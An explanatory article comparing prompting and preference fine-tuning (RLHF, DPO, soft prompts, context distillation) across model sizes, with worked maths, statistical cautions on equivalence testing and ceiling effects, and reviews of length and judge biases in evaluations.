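# Prompting and preference fine-tuning compared across model sizes

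## What do prompting and preference fine-tuning each change in a model?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting what comes next. The two main ways to change its behavior are prompting and preference fine-tuning, and the chatbots that most people use rely on both. Prompting changes the text the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction, and leaves the model itself unchanged. Preference fine-tuning trains the model further on records of which of two or more answers people (or a judge model) preferred. Researchers measure each method by its gain, which is the score with the method minus the score of a control, the same model without the prompt or the training under test. Whether the two gains change in the same way as models grow is an open question. It matters in practice because a prompt can take minutes to write, while preference fine-tuning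 needs data, computation and access to the model's weights.

### Tokens, parameters and two kinds of model

A model processes and generates text as tokens. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, defines a token as a word or part of a word, and parameters as the numerical weights that training adjusts to reduce prediction error. To write an answer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a sampling program picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. Model size is the number of parameters, so an 8B model has eight billion.

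The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once, and the prompt and the conversation must both fit in it. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, had a window of 2,048 tokens, or roughly three pages of English (Brown, Mann et al., 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). Current models accept far more.

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The resulting pretrained model continues a prompt rather than answering it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further on human feedback, and compared the two. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3 produced more requests of the same kind, such as explaining gravity or the big bang to a six-year-old, while InstructGPT began to answer. GPT-3's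 reply is a reasonable prediction, because the prompt could easily have come from a list of exercises.

InstructGPT is an early instruct model, meaning a model that its developer has already trained to follow instructions, usually with some preference fine-tuning. This earlier training affects how to interpret almost every comparison of prompting and preference fine-tuning. A prompt for a pretrained model has to establish that there is a question and that an answer should follow, while a prompt for an instruct model can take this for granted. When a study applies preference fine-tuning to an instruct model, the control has usually had a good deal of it already, so the study measures the effect of adding more.

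A model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to input $x$ with probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$. Prompting adds a context $c$ to the input and leaves $\theta$ unchanged, so the model samples from $p_\theta(y \mid c, x)$. Fine-tuning replaces $\theta$ with new parameters $\theta'$, so the model samples from $p_{\theta'}(y \mid x)$.

### Kinds of prompting

The simplest prompt is a plain instruction. Brown and colleagues called this zero-shot prompting. In their terms, one-shot prompting adds a single worked example, and few-shot prompting adds as many as fit in the context window (typically 10 to 100). *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reproduces their illustration, in which the word "cheese" and an arrow follow the instruction "Translate English to French", with or without some finished translations in between. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions,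 GPT-3 scored 64.3% with the instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many.

It is less clear what the examples do inside the model. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned a task from the examples or recognised one it had met in training. If it mostly recognises tasks, a prompt can only select among the behaviours its weights already support. Small changes in wording or layout can also change scores a great deal. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier finding that reordering the examples alone took GPT-3 from 54.3% to 93.4% on a sentiment classification test. A weak result for prompting may therefore be due to the particular prompt used.

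Wei and colleagues added written reasoning to the examples in the prompt. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. A standard example gives only the answer, 11, while theirs first explains that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model was then asked about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. It answered 27 when given standard examples, but with the worked ones it wrote out the subtraction and addition and reached 9. According to Türkoğlu, worked examples raised the score of Google's 540B PaLM model on GSM8K, a benchmark of such problems, from 17.9% to 56.9%. The gains appeared only at around 100B parameters; smaller models wrote fluent steps that did not follow from one another. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that later work found a bare instruction, "Let's think step by step", could produce the same behaviour.

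That threshold no longer applies, because developers have since trained the behaviour into models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning (training on rewards for the answers a model generates), and its score on a competition mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during that training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the same shift. The Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, used to advise models to show their work before answering hard calculations, but current models learn this in training. A prompt's gain over the unprompted model can therefore disappear because the unprompted model now does what the prompt asks for.

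A system prompt is text that whoever runs the service places ahead of the conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that in the Claude apps, this text supplies up-to-date information and encourages certain behaviours, such as discussing topics factually, and that the company revises it periodically. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that deployed systems typically personalise responses by putting information about the user into the system prompt. A description of the user in ordinary language is called a profile prompt.

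Training partly determines how much weight a model gives its system prompt. OpenAI assigns every instruction a level of authority based on its source and wants its models to follow the one with more authority when two conflict. No prompt should override certain rules, but users and developers can change defaults such as tone and format. Prompting works as well as it does on instruct models because fine-tuning taught them to follow prompts, so the two methods are not entirely separate.

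Models follow the instructions in a prompt imperfectly, especially when there are many. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, had an instruction-following rate of 0.88 when a prompt held two instructions and 0.66 when it held ten. The rate fell for every model tested. A profile prompt that lists ten of a user's wishes would presumably have the same problem.

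### Preference fine-tuning, step by step

Preference fine-tuning usually starts from a model that has already learned to imitate good answers written by people. The developer has the model write two answers to the same input $x$, and a person picks one. Each record holds the input, the chosen answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. For example, many people who couldn't write a good condolence letter can tell which of two is better.

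Next comes a model of the choice itself. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that each answer has a hidden reward $r(x, y)$. If two answers to the same input have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference counts. Rewards of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73, and so do rewards of 12 and 11.

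When many people's choices are pooled into one dataset, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model cannot distinguish disagreement between people from indecision in one person. If 60% of people prefer answer 1 and the other 40% firmly prefer answer 2, the best-fitting rewards differ by about 0.4, as they would for a single person who picks answer 1 six times in ten. Preference fine-tuning on pooled choices, which produces one model for everyone, has the same limitation.

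The older route from choices to a new model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer trains a separate network, the reward model, to give chosen answers higher scores than rejected ones, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$ averaged over the data. The language model then generates fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to maximise

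$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x, y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The second term penalizes the model for drifting from $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could start producing answers unlike any the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are unreliable, or produce only a few high-scoring replies.

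This pipeline produced InstructGPT. According to Türkoğlu, the reinforcement learning stage for the largest version took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation (processing speed multiplied by time), compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. OpenAI concluded that the procedure has little capacity to teach new abilities because it uses less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, so one way to think of it is that it "unlocks" abilities the model already had but that were hard to reach by prompt engineering. On this reading, prompting and preference fine-tuning both draw on the model's existing abilities but differ in how well they bring them out.

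### DPO and a worked pair

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the RLHF objective above, which has a known exact solution: take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, that equation expresses the reward through the model that would be optimal for it,

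$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant. Computing $Z(x)$ means summing over every possible answer, which is far too expensive. But the two answers in a pair respond to the same input and share the same $Z(x)$, and Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between their rewards, so the troublesome term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from the pairs:

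$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

averaged over the dataset.

At the start of training, the model equals its reference, so both log-ratios for a pair of answers are 0, the modelled probability that the person prefers the chosen answer is 0.5, and the loss is 0.693. If the log-ratio later reaches +2 for the chosen answer and −1 for the rejected one, the model gives the chosen answer about 7.4 times its original probability and the rejected answer about 0.37 times. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is then $0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3$, the modelled probability is $\sigma(0.3) = 0.574$, and the loss is $-\log 0.574$, or about 0.554.

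A 7.4-fold increase in an answer's probability can come from small changes to each token. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so in a 100-token answer, a total increase of 2 means about 2% more probability per token on average.

For the same pair and log-ratios, a $\beta$ of 0.5 would give a margin of 1.5, a modelled probability of 0.82 and a loss of 0.20, leaving little to gain from further training on this example. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from its reference before the loss becomes small. The size of each update also depends on how wrong the model still is. Rafailov and colleagues show that training on a pair makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a weight of $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. This weight is 0.43 for this pair at the original $\beta$ and approaches zero as the margin widens. They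 tested the method on models of up to 6B parameters. Other researchers have since proposed variants of the loss, including one that also learns parameters for each user.

Updating billions of weights takes a lot of memory, so many studies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix and trains two thin matrices, whose product it adds to the original. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, two matrices of rank 8 have 65,536 entries in total, or 0.4% as many. *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024) gives saving compute and memory as the purpose of the technique. LoRA does not determine the training objective, so one can minimise the DPO loss by training either the LoRA matrices or the full weights.

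### Methods between the two

Before a model processes a token, it converts it to a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. A developer can also place extra vectors in front of the input that correspond to no word in the vocabulary. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, trained such vectors on labelled examples while keeping the model itself frozen. The trained vectors are called a soft prompt. For the largest model in their study, which has 11 billion parameters, a soft prompt of five vectors contains 20,480 trainable numbers.

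Soft prompts were tested on T5, a family of Google models in five sizes, using SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tests. In the small models, soft prompts scored well below full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. The gap narrowed as the models got larger and closed at 11 billion parameters. The largest model also did well with a soft prompt only one vector long, while most of the smaller ones needed longer prompts. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, likewise reports that the two methods become comparable at around 10 billion parameters.

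This result is narrower than a general finding that prompting catches up with training, because the soft prompts were themselves trained on labelled data. The comparison was also with supervised fine-tuning on the same tasks, which involved no human preferences. Prompts made of words did worse than fine-tuning. GPT-3, with worked examples in its prompt, scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, while the fully fine-tuned 11B T5 scored 89.3 with a sixteenth of the parameters. Lester and colleagues mostly could not interpret their learned vectors. So in a large enough model, changing the input can achieve nearly as much on these tests as retraining the weights, provided someone can find the right input, which may not be expressible in ordinary language.

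Context distillation goes the opposite way and moves a prompt's effect into the weights. Fine-tuning on the prompt's text doesn't achieve this, because it makes the model more likely to produce similar text rather than to predict what comes after it. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a toy example. A model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 will expect 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list won't start with 64, but will give a higher probability to counting sequences.

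Their remedy is to train the model to behave as though the prompt were there. A frozen copy of the model, with the prompt $C$ in front, assigns probabilities to ordinary text $X$, and the new model, without the prompt, learns to match them by minimising

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big).$$

Askell and colleagues, then at Anthropic, trained a model to behave as if it had been given a prompt of fourteen example conversations between a person and a polite, accurate assistant. Contractors who compared it with a model given the actual prompt slightly preferred the prompted model, choosing it about 53% of the time. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) extended this distillation from one fixed prompt to a general framework and observed that any improvement in prompting raises the limit on what distillation can achieve. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist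 Tokens* (2023) combined the technique with soft prompts by having a model condense each new prompt into a few special tokens, so the developer doesn't need a separate training run for each prompt.

Models trained with newer versions of context distillation can outperform the prompted model they learn from. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) had a model write answers without the prompt, then trained it, token by token, toward outputs to which the prompted model assigned high probability. They used a system prompt optimised for medical questions and measured accuracy on 500 held-out items.

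| Model | No prompt | With the prompt | Prompt distilled into the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 59.4 | 66.4 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68.4 | 72.2 | 76.7 |

The distilled models had an advantage because they were trained on the dataset's training questions and the prompted ones were not. Still, they learned from the prompted model's own probabilities. The smaller model gained more from both the prompt and its distillation, though two models and one benchmark are weak evidence of a trend.

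### Two expectations about larger models

These mechanisms support two different predictions about what happens as models grow. One is that prompting should catch up with preference fine-tuning. If fine-tuning mostly brings out behaviour the weights already support, then a model that follows instructions well enough should produce the same behaviour when asked, and larger models follow instructions better. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) tested instruction following in Qwen3.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, by telling the models to choose an incorrect option. The smallest models still chose the correct one. Larger models complied much more often, and the shift came at roughly 4B to 9B parameters, where the exact wording of the instruction also mattered most. Kirk and colleagues, who ran their own prompting conditions on 8B and 70B models, expect that prompting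 "likely performs better at the frontier", meaning among the most capable deployed systems.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, states that making language models bigger does not inherently make them better at following a user's intent. The prediction that prompting will catch up with preference fine-tuning as models grow therefore seems most likely to hold for instruct models, which have already been trained to follow prompts.

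The other prediction is that a gap should remain, because prompts leave out some of what people want. A person can choose between two answers without knowing why, and the model can still learn from that choice in training. Kirk and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on individual choices may capture preferences that "cannot be articulated in natural language". OpenAI, which has put more effort than most into writing down desired behaviour, does not expect explicit rules to capture everything that matters about it. Askell and colleagues had a related worry that prompts in general may only get a model to imitate some blend of its training data, and so never raise its performance above what is found there.

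The little direct evidence on how much of what people want goes unsaid suggests a small effect. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) predicted how people would rank AI answers, either from sliders on which they had stated what mattered to them or from feedback they had given in other conversations. Pairwise accuracy was 0.36 percentage points higher with the feedback (95% interval 0.12 to 0.60). This small advantage was over sliders, which are a cruder way to state preferences than a well-written paragraph.

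The disagreement is about what preference fine-tuning teaches a model. If it mostly teaches things like "be more specific" or "write a bit more", anyone can put that in a prompt, and the gap between the gains from prompting and fine-tuning should shrink toward zero as models get better at following instructions. If much of what it teaches is hard to put into words, the gap should shrink for a while and then level off.

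## When do two methods give the same gain?

To compare gains across model sizes, let $S_0(N)$ be the control's score at size $N$, $S_P(N)$ the score of the same model with a prompt, and $S_F(N)$ its score after preference fine-tuning. The two gains are

$$G_P(N) = S_P(N) - S_0(N), \qquad G_F(N) = S_F(N) - S_0(N),$$

and the gap between them is

$$D(N) = G_F(N) - G_P(N) = S_F(N) - S_P(N).$$

The control cancels out of the gap between the two methods' gains only if both methods start from the same model. If a study prompts one model and trains another, the gap also includes any initial difference between the two models.

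The methods give similar gains at size $N$ if $D(N)$ is too close to zero to matter in practice. The effect of scale is the change in $D$ between sizes. If fine-tuning leads prompting by 5 points at 8B and by 2 points at 70B, the gap shrinks by 3 points. Measuring this change requires four scores, one for each method at each size. Kirk and colleagues prompted models of 8B and 70B but fine-tuned only the 8B one, so their experiment can estimate the gap at 8B but not how it changes with size.

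The change in the gap is also harder to measure than either gain. If each of the four scores has an independent standard error of 1 point, the gap at one size has a standard error of 1.4 points, and the change in the gap has a standard error of 2. The 95% interval is then about ±4 points, so a study that found the gap shrinking by 3 points couldn't rule out no change.

### No significant difference is not equality

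In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared DPO with 19 variants on GSM8K, training a 1.5B model five times with each method. The best variant, ORPO, scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, with a p-value of 0.013. Because there were 19 comparisons, Li required a p-value below 0.0026 and concluded that none of the variants improves on DPO. But the reported means and spreads imply an uncorrected 95% interval of roughly 1 to 7 points for ORPO's lead. Some of that lead is probably luck, since ORPO was the best of 19, but the data are far from showing that ORPO and DPO are equal.

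To show equality, a researcher has to state in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter, called the equivalence margin, and rule out anything larger. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST), one for each direction. At the 5% level, two methods pass if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies inside the margin. For example, *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared a trained 1.5B model with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on a 5-point rating scale. The difference was 0.115 points, with a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.229. The models passed with the chosen margin of 0.25, but would have failed with a margin of 0.2.

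A researcher who picks the equivalence margin after seeing the data can choose whether two methods count as equivalent. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), 5 of 10 pairs of models were equivalent at a margin of 0.02 in prediction loss, and all 10 were equivalent at 0.03. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) justifies its margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale as about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares models on English and Korean puzzles, uses a margin of 10 points. That would be too wide for comparing prompting with fine-tuning, because the whole gain from either is often less than 10 points.

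Narrow margins need a lot of data. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives the number of test questions needed when two models answer the same ones:

$$n \approx \frac{6.18\, p_d}{m^2},$$

where $m$ is the margin and $p_d$ is the share of questions that one model gets right and the other wrong. If the true difference is zero, this gives each of the two one-sided tests an 80% chance of passing, but only about a 60% chance that both pass. Raising that to 80% takes nearly 40% more questions. By Singh's formula, with 12% disagreement, a margin of 2 points takes about 1,855 questions, and a margin of 1 point takes four times as many. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. Singh's disagreement rates come from models and their compressed copies. A prompted model and a fine-tuned one probably disagree more often, and so would need more questions.

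### The ceiling problem

Suppose a method raises a small model's accuracy from 60% to 80% and a large model's from 95% to 97.5%. The gains are 20 and 2.5 percentage points, so the large model's gain is seven-eighths smaller. In log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, the gains are 0.98 and 0.72, so the large model's is about a quarter smaller. As a share of errors removed, the gains are equal, because the method halves both models' errors.

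The gap between two methods has the same problem. Suppose fine-tuning halves the errors at both sizes, while prompting removes a quarter of them.

| Model | Control | Prompted | Fine-tuned | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds | Fine-tuned errors ÷ prompted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 70% | 80% | 10 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Large | 95% | 96.25% | 97.5% | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.67 |

In points, prompting seems to have almost caught up, but as a share of errors nothing has changed.

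Whether two gains are equal can depend on the scale used to measure them. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) raised this problem for psychology experiments that measure the probability of a response. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates it with a drive of 100 km. Speeding up by 10 km/h saves 30 minutes if the original speed is 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it is 60 km/h. A difference between gains is called a removable interaction if a change of scale, such as from time to speed, can remove it.

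Any rescaling that keeps scores in the same order can change the size of the gap between two methods but not which one is ahead, so it can't remove a crossover. Claims about which method is ahead at a given size are therefore safer than claims about how fast a gap is closing. Li found a crossover between supervised fine-tuning and SimPO, a DPO variant that needs no reference model. On GSM8K, SimPO scored 38.7% to supervised fine-tuning's 54.4% at 1.5B, but 85.8% to its 76.4% at 7B.

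*Propensity Inference* (2026) argues for using log-odds because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger relative change than a rise from 50% to 54%. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) used log-odds to analyse several model families on mathematics problems in 15 languages. Even in log-odds, the gain from letting a model reason before answering shrank as models grew, which is better evidence of a real trend than a shrinking gain in percentage points would be.

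The right scale depends on the purpose, though. If a task needs 20 correct answers in a row and errors are independent, going from 95% to 97.5% accuracy per answer raises the chance of success from 36% to 60%, while going from 60% to 80% raises it from almost zero to 1%. The larger model gains far more on this measure. Studies should report the raw scores of the control and both methods at every size, so that readers can convert them to the scale they need.

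### What the common measures leave out

A win rate is the share of comparisons that a model's answers win against a fixed opponent, with ties counting as half. It doesn't measure how much better the winning answers were, and a large model may beat an old opponent almost every time, which leaves little room to show further gains. Using each model size's own control as the opponent avoids this second problem, but a 60% win rate over a weak control may be quite a different improvement from the same win rate over a strong one.

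Elo ratings, which come from chess, put the log-odds of winning on a scale where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If the percentages in the ceiling example were win rates, the gains would be 170 and 125 Elo points. Elo has no ceiling, but it gives each model a single strength, so it doesn't account for different people preferring different models. Ratings can also change when the mix of prompts or voters changes.

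An odds ratio is the odds with a method divided by the odds without it, so it doesn't show the starting rate. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 33% to 50% both give an odds ratio of about 2.

Ratings from 0 to 100 record how strongly people feel, but one person's 70 may be another's 85. Willingness to pay has a natural unit, but it depends on income, and people may bid differently when no money changes hands. Kirk and colleagues used both, along with rankings, to compare pooled preference fine-tuning with a personalised version that also learned parameters for each user. Participants rated the personalised model 1.46 points higher, a significant difference. Their hypothetical bids for it were $0.10 a week higher, which just missed significance after correction (p = 0.052). When they ranked the models, the difference in how often each came first was not significant (p = 0.31). These results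 probably differ because the effect of personalisation is small and ratings are a finer measure than rankings.

Benchmark accuracy depends on how a program extracts the answer. Li's 3B control scored 10.7% under strict scoring, which requires the exact answer format, and 62.9% under lenient scoring, which doesn't. Supervised fine-tuning raised the strict score by about 8 points, but Li's figures imply that it lowered the lenient score by about 18 points. Li's crossover also depends on the scoring method. At 7B, SimPO leads supervised fine-tuning by 9.4 points under strict scoring and by less than 1 point under lenient scoring.

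### Answer length and model judges

People tend to prefer longer answers, and it is hard to tell how much of this is bias. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers compare legal texts that a model had written at different levels of quality. The better text was almost always longer. In a follow-up, the researchers regenerated the weaker texts to be longer than the better ones and showed 300 pairs to lawyers who had judged the originals. The share preferring the better text fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

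If the length effect reversed and everything else stayed the same, length accounts for 13.3 points of the original 20.3-point lead over chance, and other qualities account for 7.0. But Yang and colleagues point out that the longer texts may have contained more useful analysis, in which case part of the 13.3 points reflects a real difference in quality.

Many studies replace people with a model judge, which is cheaper but has its own biases. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini favored longer answers 11.3 points more than human annotators did, while Qwen2.5-7B favored them 1.9 points less. The judges also tended to pick whichever answer came first. Showing each pair in both orders exposes this bias. In English comparisons, the judges picked the answer shown first both times in 18.9% of cases and the answer shown second both times in 2.2%.

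*Play Favorites* (2025) found that, as judges, GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own outputs too highly, and that both the GPT and Claude families favored outputs from their own family. This bias matters especially when the judge also supplied the preferences for training, because only the fine-tuned model was trained on that judge's preferences.

One remedy for length bias is the length-controlled win rate, best known from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a model judge compares answers to 805 prompts. *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes it as an estimate of the win rate if both answers had been the same length. In the notation of *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026), the method fits

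$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\big(\gamma + \alpha \tanh(\Delta\ell) + \beta d\big),$$

where $\Delta\ell$ is the standardised difference in length, $d$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and $\gamma$ is the advantage that remains. It then sets $\Delta\ell$ to zero and averages over the prompts. For instance, with $\gamma = 0.4$, $\alpha = 0.8$, $d = 0$ and answers one standard unit longer than the opponent's, the raw win rate is 73% and the length-controlled one is 60%.

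Correcting for length can matter even for methods that restrain it. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), a 4B model trained with such a method scored 20.4 on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard-v2, another benchmark with a model judge, and 17.3 after length control. A simpler remedy is to compare only answers of nearly equal length. *reWordBench* (2025) limited the difference to 3 tokens, which left only 100 to 250 pairs in each setting.

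Both remedies treat length as something to correct for. But if fine-tuning teaches a model to give the fuller answers people want, controlling for length removes part of a real gain. Telling the prompted model how long its answers should be would often be a better way to compare the two methods. If that closes the gap, a user could have gotten the same gain by adding one sentence to the prompt.

### What a fair test needs

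Li's study covers four sizes of one model family but doesn't test prompting, and its preference pairs come from a model's own answers to mathematics problems. Kirk and colleagues tested both methods on people, but trained only one size. A test of whether the gap changes with size would combine the two designs and meet these conditions:

- It uses one model family at several sizes and applies both methods to the same control at each. As Enevoldsen and colleagues note, models in a family share their architecture, tokenizer and mix of training data, so size is easier to isolate. The training procedure should be the same throughout too. Li used LoRA at 7B and updated all the weights in the main comparison at smaller sizes, though a check at 3B found little difference between the two.
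- It puts equal effort into tuning prompts and training. Li ran each DPO variant with its published default settings, and some might have done better with tuning. Comparing the best of twenty training runs with the first prompt someone wrote would be worse. Both methods should get a fixed budget of attempts, with the winners chosen on questions that are not in the final test.
- It gives both methods the same preference data. In one of Kirk and colleagues' prompting conditions, GPT-4o summarised each person's past conversations and choices into a profile, so the prompt drew on the same records as the training. Another condition gave the model only demographic details. A poor result there could be due to missing information rather than to prompting.
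- It repeats the runs and checks that they really differ. Li found that a software fault had made most supposedly separate training runs identical. After the fix, two DPO runs at 3B scored 16.5% and 12.4%, a difference larger than many reported gains. For prompting, repetition means several wordings of the prompt as well as several samples of each answer.
- It fixes the judges, the measure and the equivalence margin before the results are in, and keeps them the same at every size.

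## Does prompting help more or less as models grow?

Studies up to 2022 found that larger models gained more from prompting. Most studies since 2024 have found that newer models gain less from advice on how to reason. Both can be true because the early studies compared several sizes of one model family, while the later ones mostly compare successive commercial models, which differ in training as well as size. Neither group provides much evidence about prompts that supply information a model lacks, such as what a particular user wants.

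### Larger models gained more from worked examples

Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125M to 175B parameters, and averaged accuracy across 42 benchmarks. The average rose steadily with size when the prompt contained only an instruction, and faster when it contained examples, so larger models gained more from examples. They caution that this average is only a rough guide. Even the largest model, when given examples, did poorly on some reading comprehension tests.

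Wei and colleagues measured how much better the same model does when its examples include written reasoning than when they give only answers. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved.

| Model | Answers only | With reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 8B | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 175B | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
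| PaLM 8B | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM 62B | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |

Their threshold of around 100B parameters is approximate, since the 62B PaLM had already tripled its score. A prompt can get a model to write out steps, but the model still has to get them right. In one problem about how many 6-inch pieces come from 4 feet of wire, the 62B model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the 540B model converted the feet to inches first and got 8.

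The improvement seems to come from the reasoning itself. Scores barely changed when the prompt had models print a row of dots before answering, which gives them extra tokens to compute with. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either.

The gain from prompting depended on problem difficulty as much as on model size. The 175B GPT-3 gained 31 points on GSM8K but lost 2 on one-step problems, where it already scored 90.9%. On MAWPS, a set of mostly easier problems, PaLM's gain fell from 18.5 points at 62B to 14.1 at 540B. Measured in log-odds, the gain rose from 0.92 to 1.30, so this decline in points is a ceiling effect.

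### Newer models need less advice on how to reason

Medprompt, developed at Microsoft, was one of the most elaborate prompting methods of the GPT-4 period. For each medical question, it finds similar solved questions, adds reasoning GPT-4 wrote for them, runs the model several times with the answer options shuffled, and takes a majority vote. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, compared it with o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. On MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions, GPT-4 scored 78.9% with a plain instruction, GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.2% with Medprompt, and o1-preview scored 96.0% with a plain instruction.

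Having seen the questions in training probably doesn't explain the result. o1-preview scored 98.2% on a Japanese medical exam held after its training data ended, compared with 92.7% for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt.

Nori and colleagues then tried parts of Medprompt on o1-preview. Including five worked examples lowered its MedQA score, while describing the task more fully helped slightly. Voting over several runs helped on every benchmark, but it uses more computation without adding information to the prompt, so this gain doesn't contradict the decline in the value of advice.

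*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reached similar conclusions. Worked examples taken from a dataset significantly lowered the scores of models specialised for reasoning. Even model-written examples lowered the scores of the most advanced of these models. A bare request to think step by step still helped, but only marginally. The paper's explanation is that examples also distract a model, because it has to adapt to their style and format. Once the model reasons well unaided, the distraction outweighs the benefit of the guidance.

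*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) reported a "Prompting Inversion" on GSM8K. It compared a prompt that asked only for step-by-step reasoning with one that added rules, telling the model to act as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and not to use common sense or outside knowledge.

| Model | Problems | No prompt | Step by step | With added rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
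| GPT-4o | 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.00% | 96.36% | 94.00% |

The rules hurt GPT-5 only in comparison with the simpler prompt. Compared with the unprompted control, they gained 9 points on GPT-4o and none on GPT-5. The evidence that the rules beat the simpler prompt on GPT-4o is weak, because their 97 to 93 lead rests on four problems with one run each. Even if all four went the same way, a sign test would give p = 0.125. The evidence that the rules did worse on GPT-5 is stronger, with 79 errors on the full set against 48 for the simpler prompt.

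The simple prompt's benefit hardly declined when measured as a share of the errors each model made without it. The prompt removed 36% of GPT-4o mini's errors, 42% of GPT-4o's and, on the full set, 39% of GPT-5's. So Khan's data show only that one restrictive prompt stopped working, which is a much narrower finding than his title suggests.

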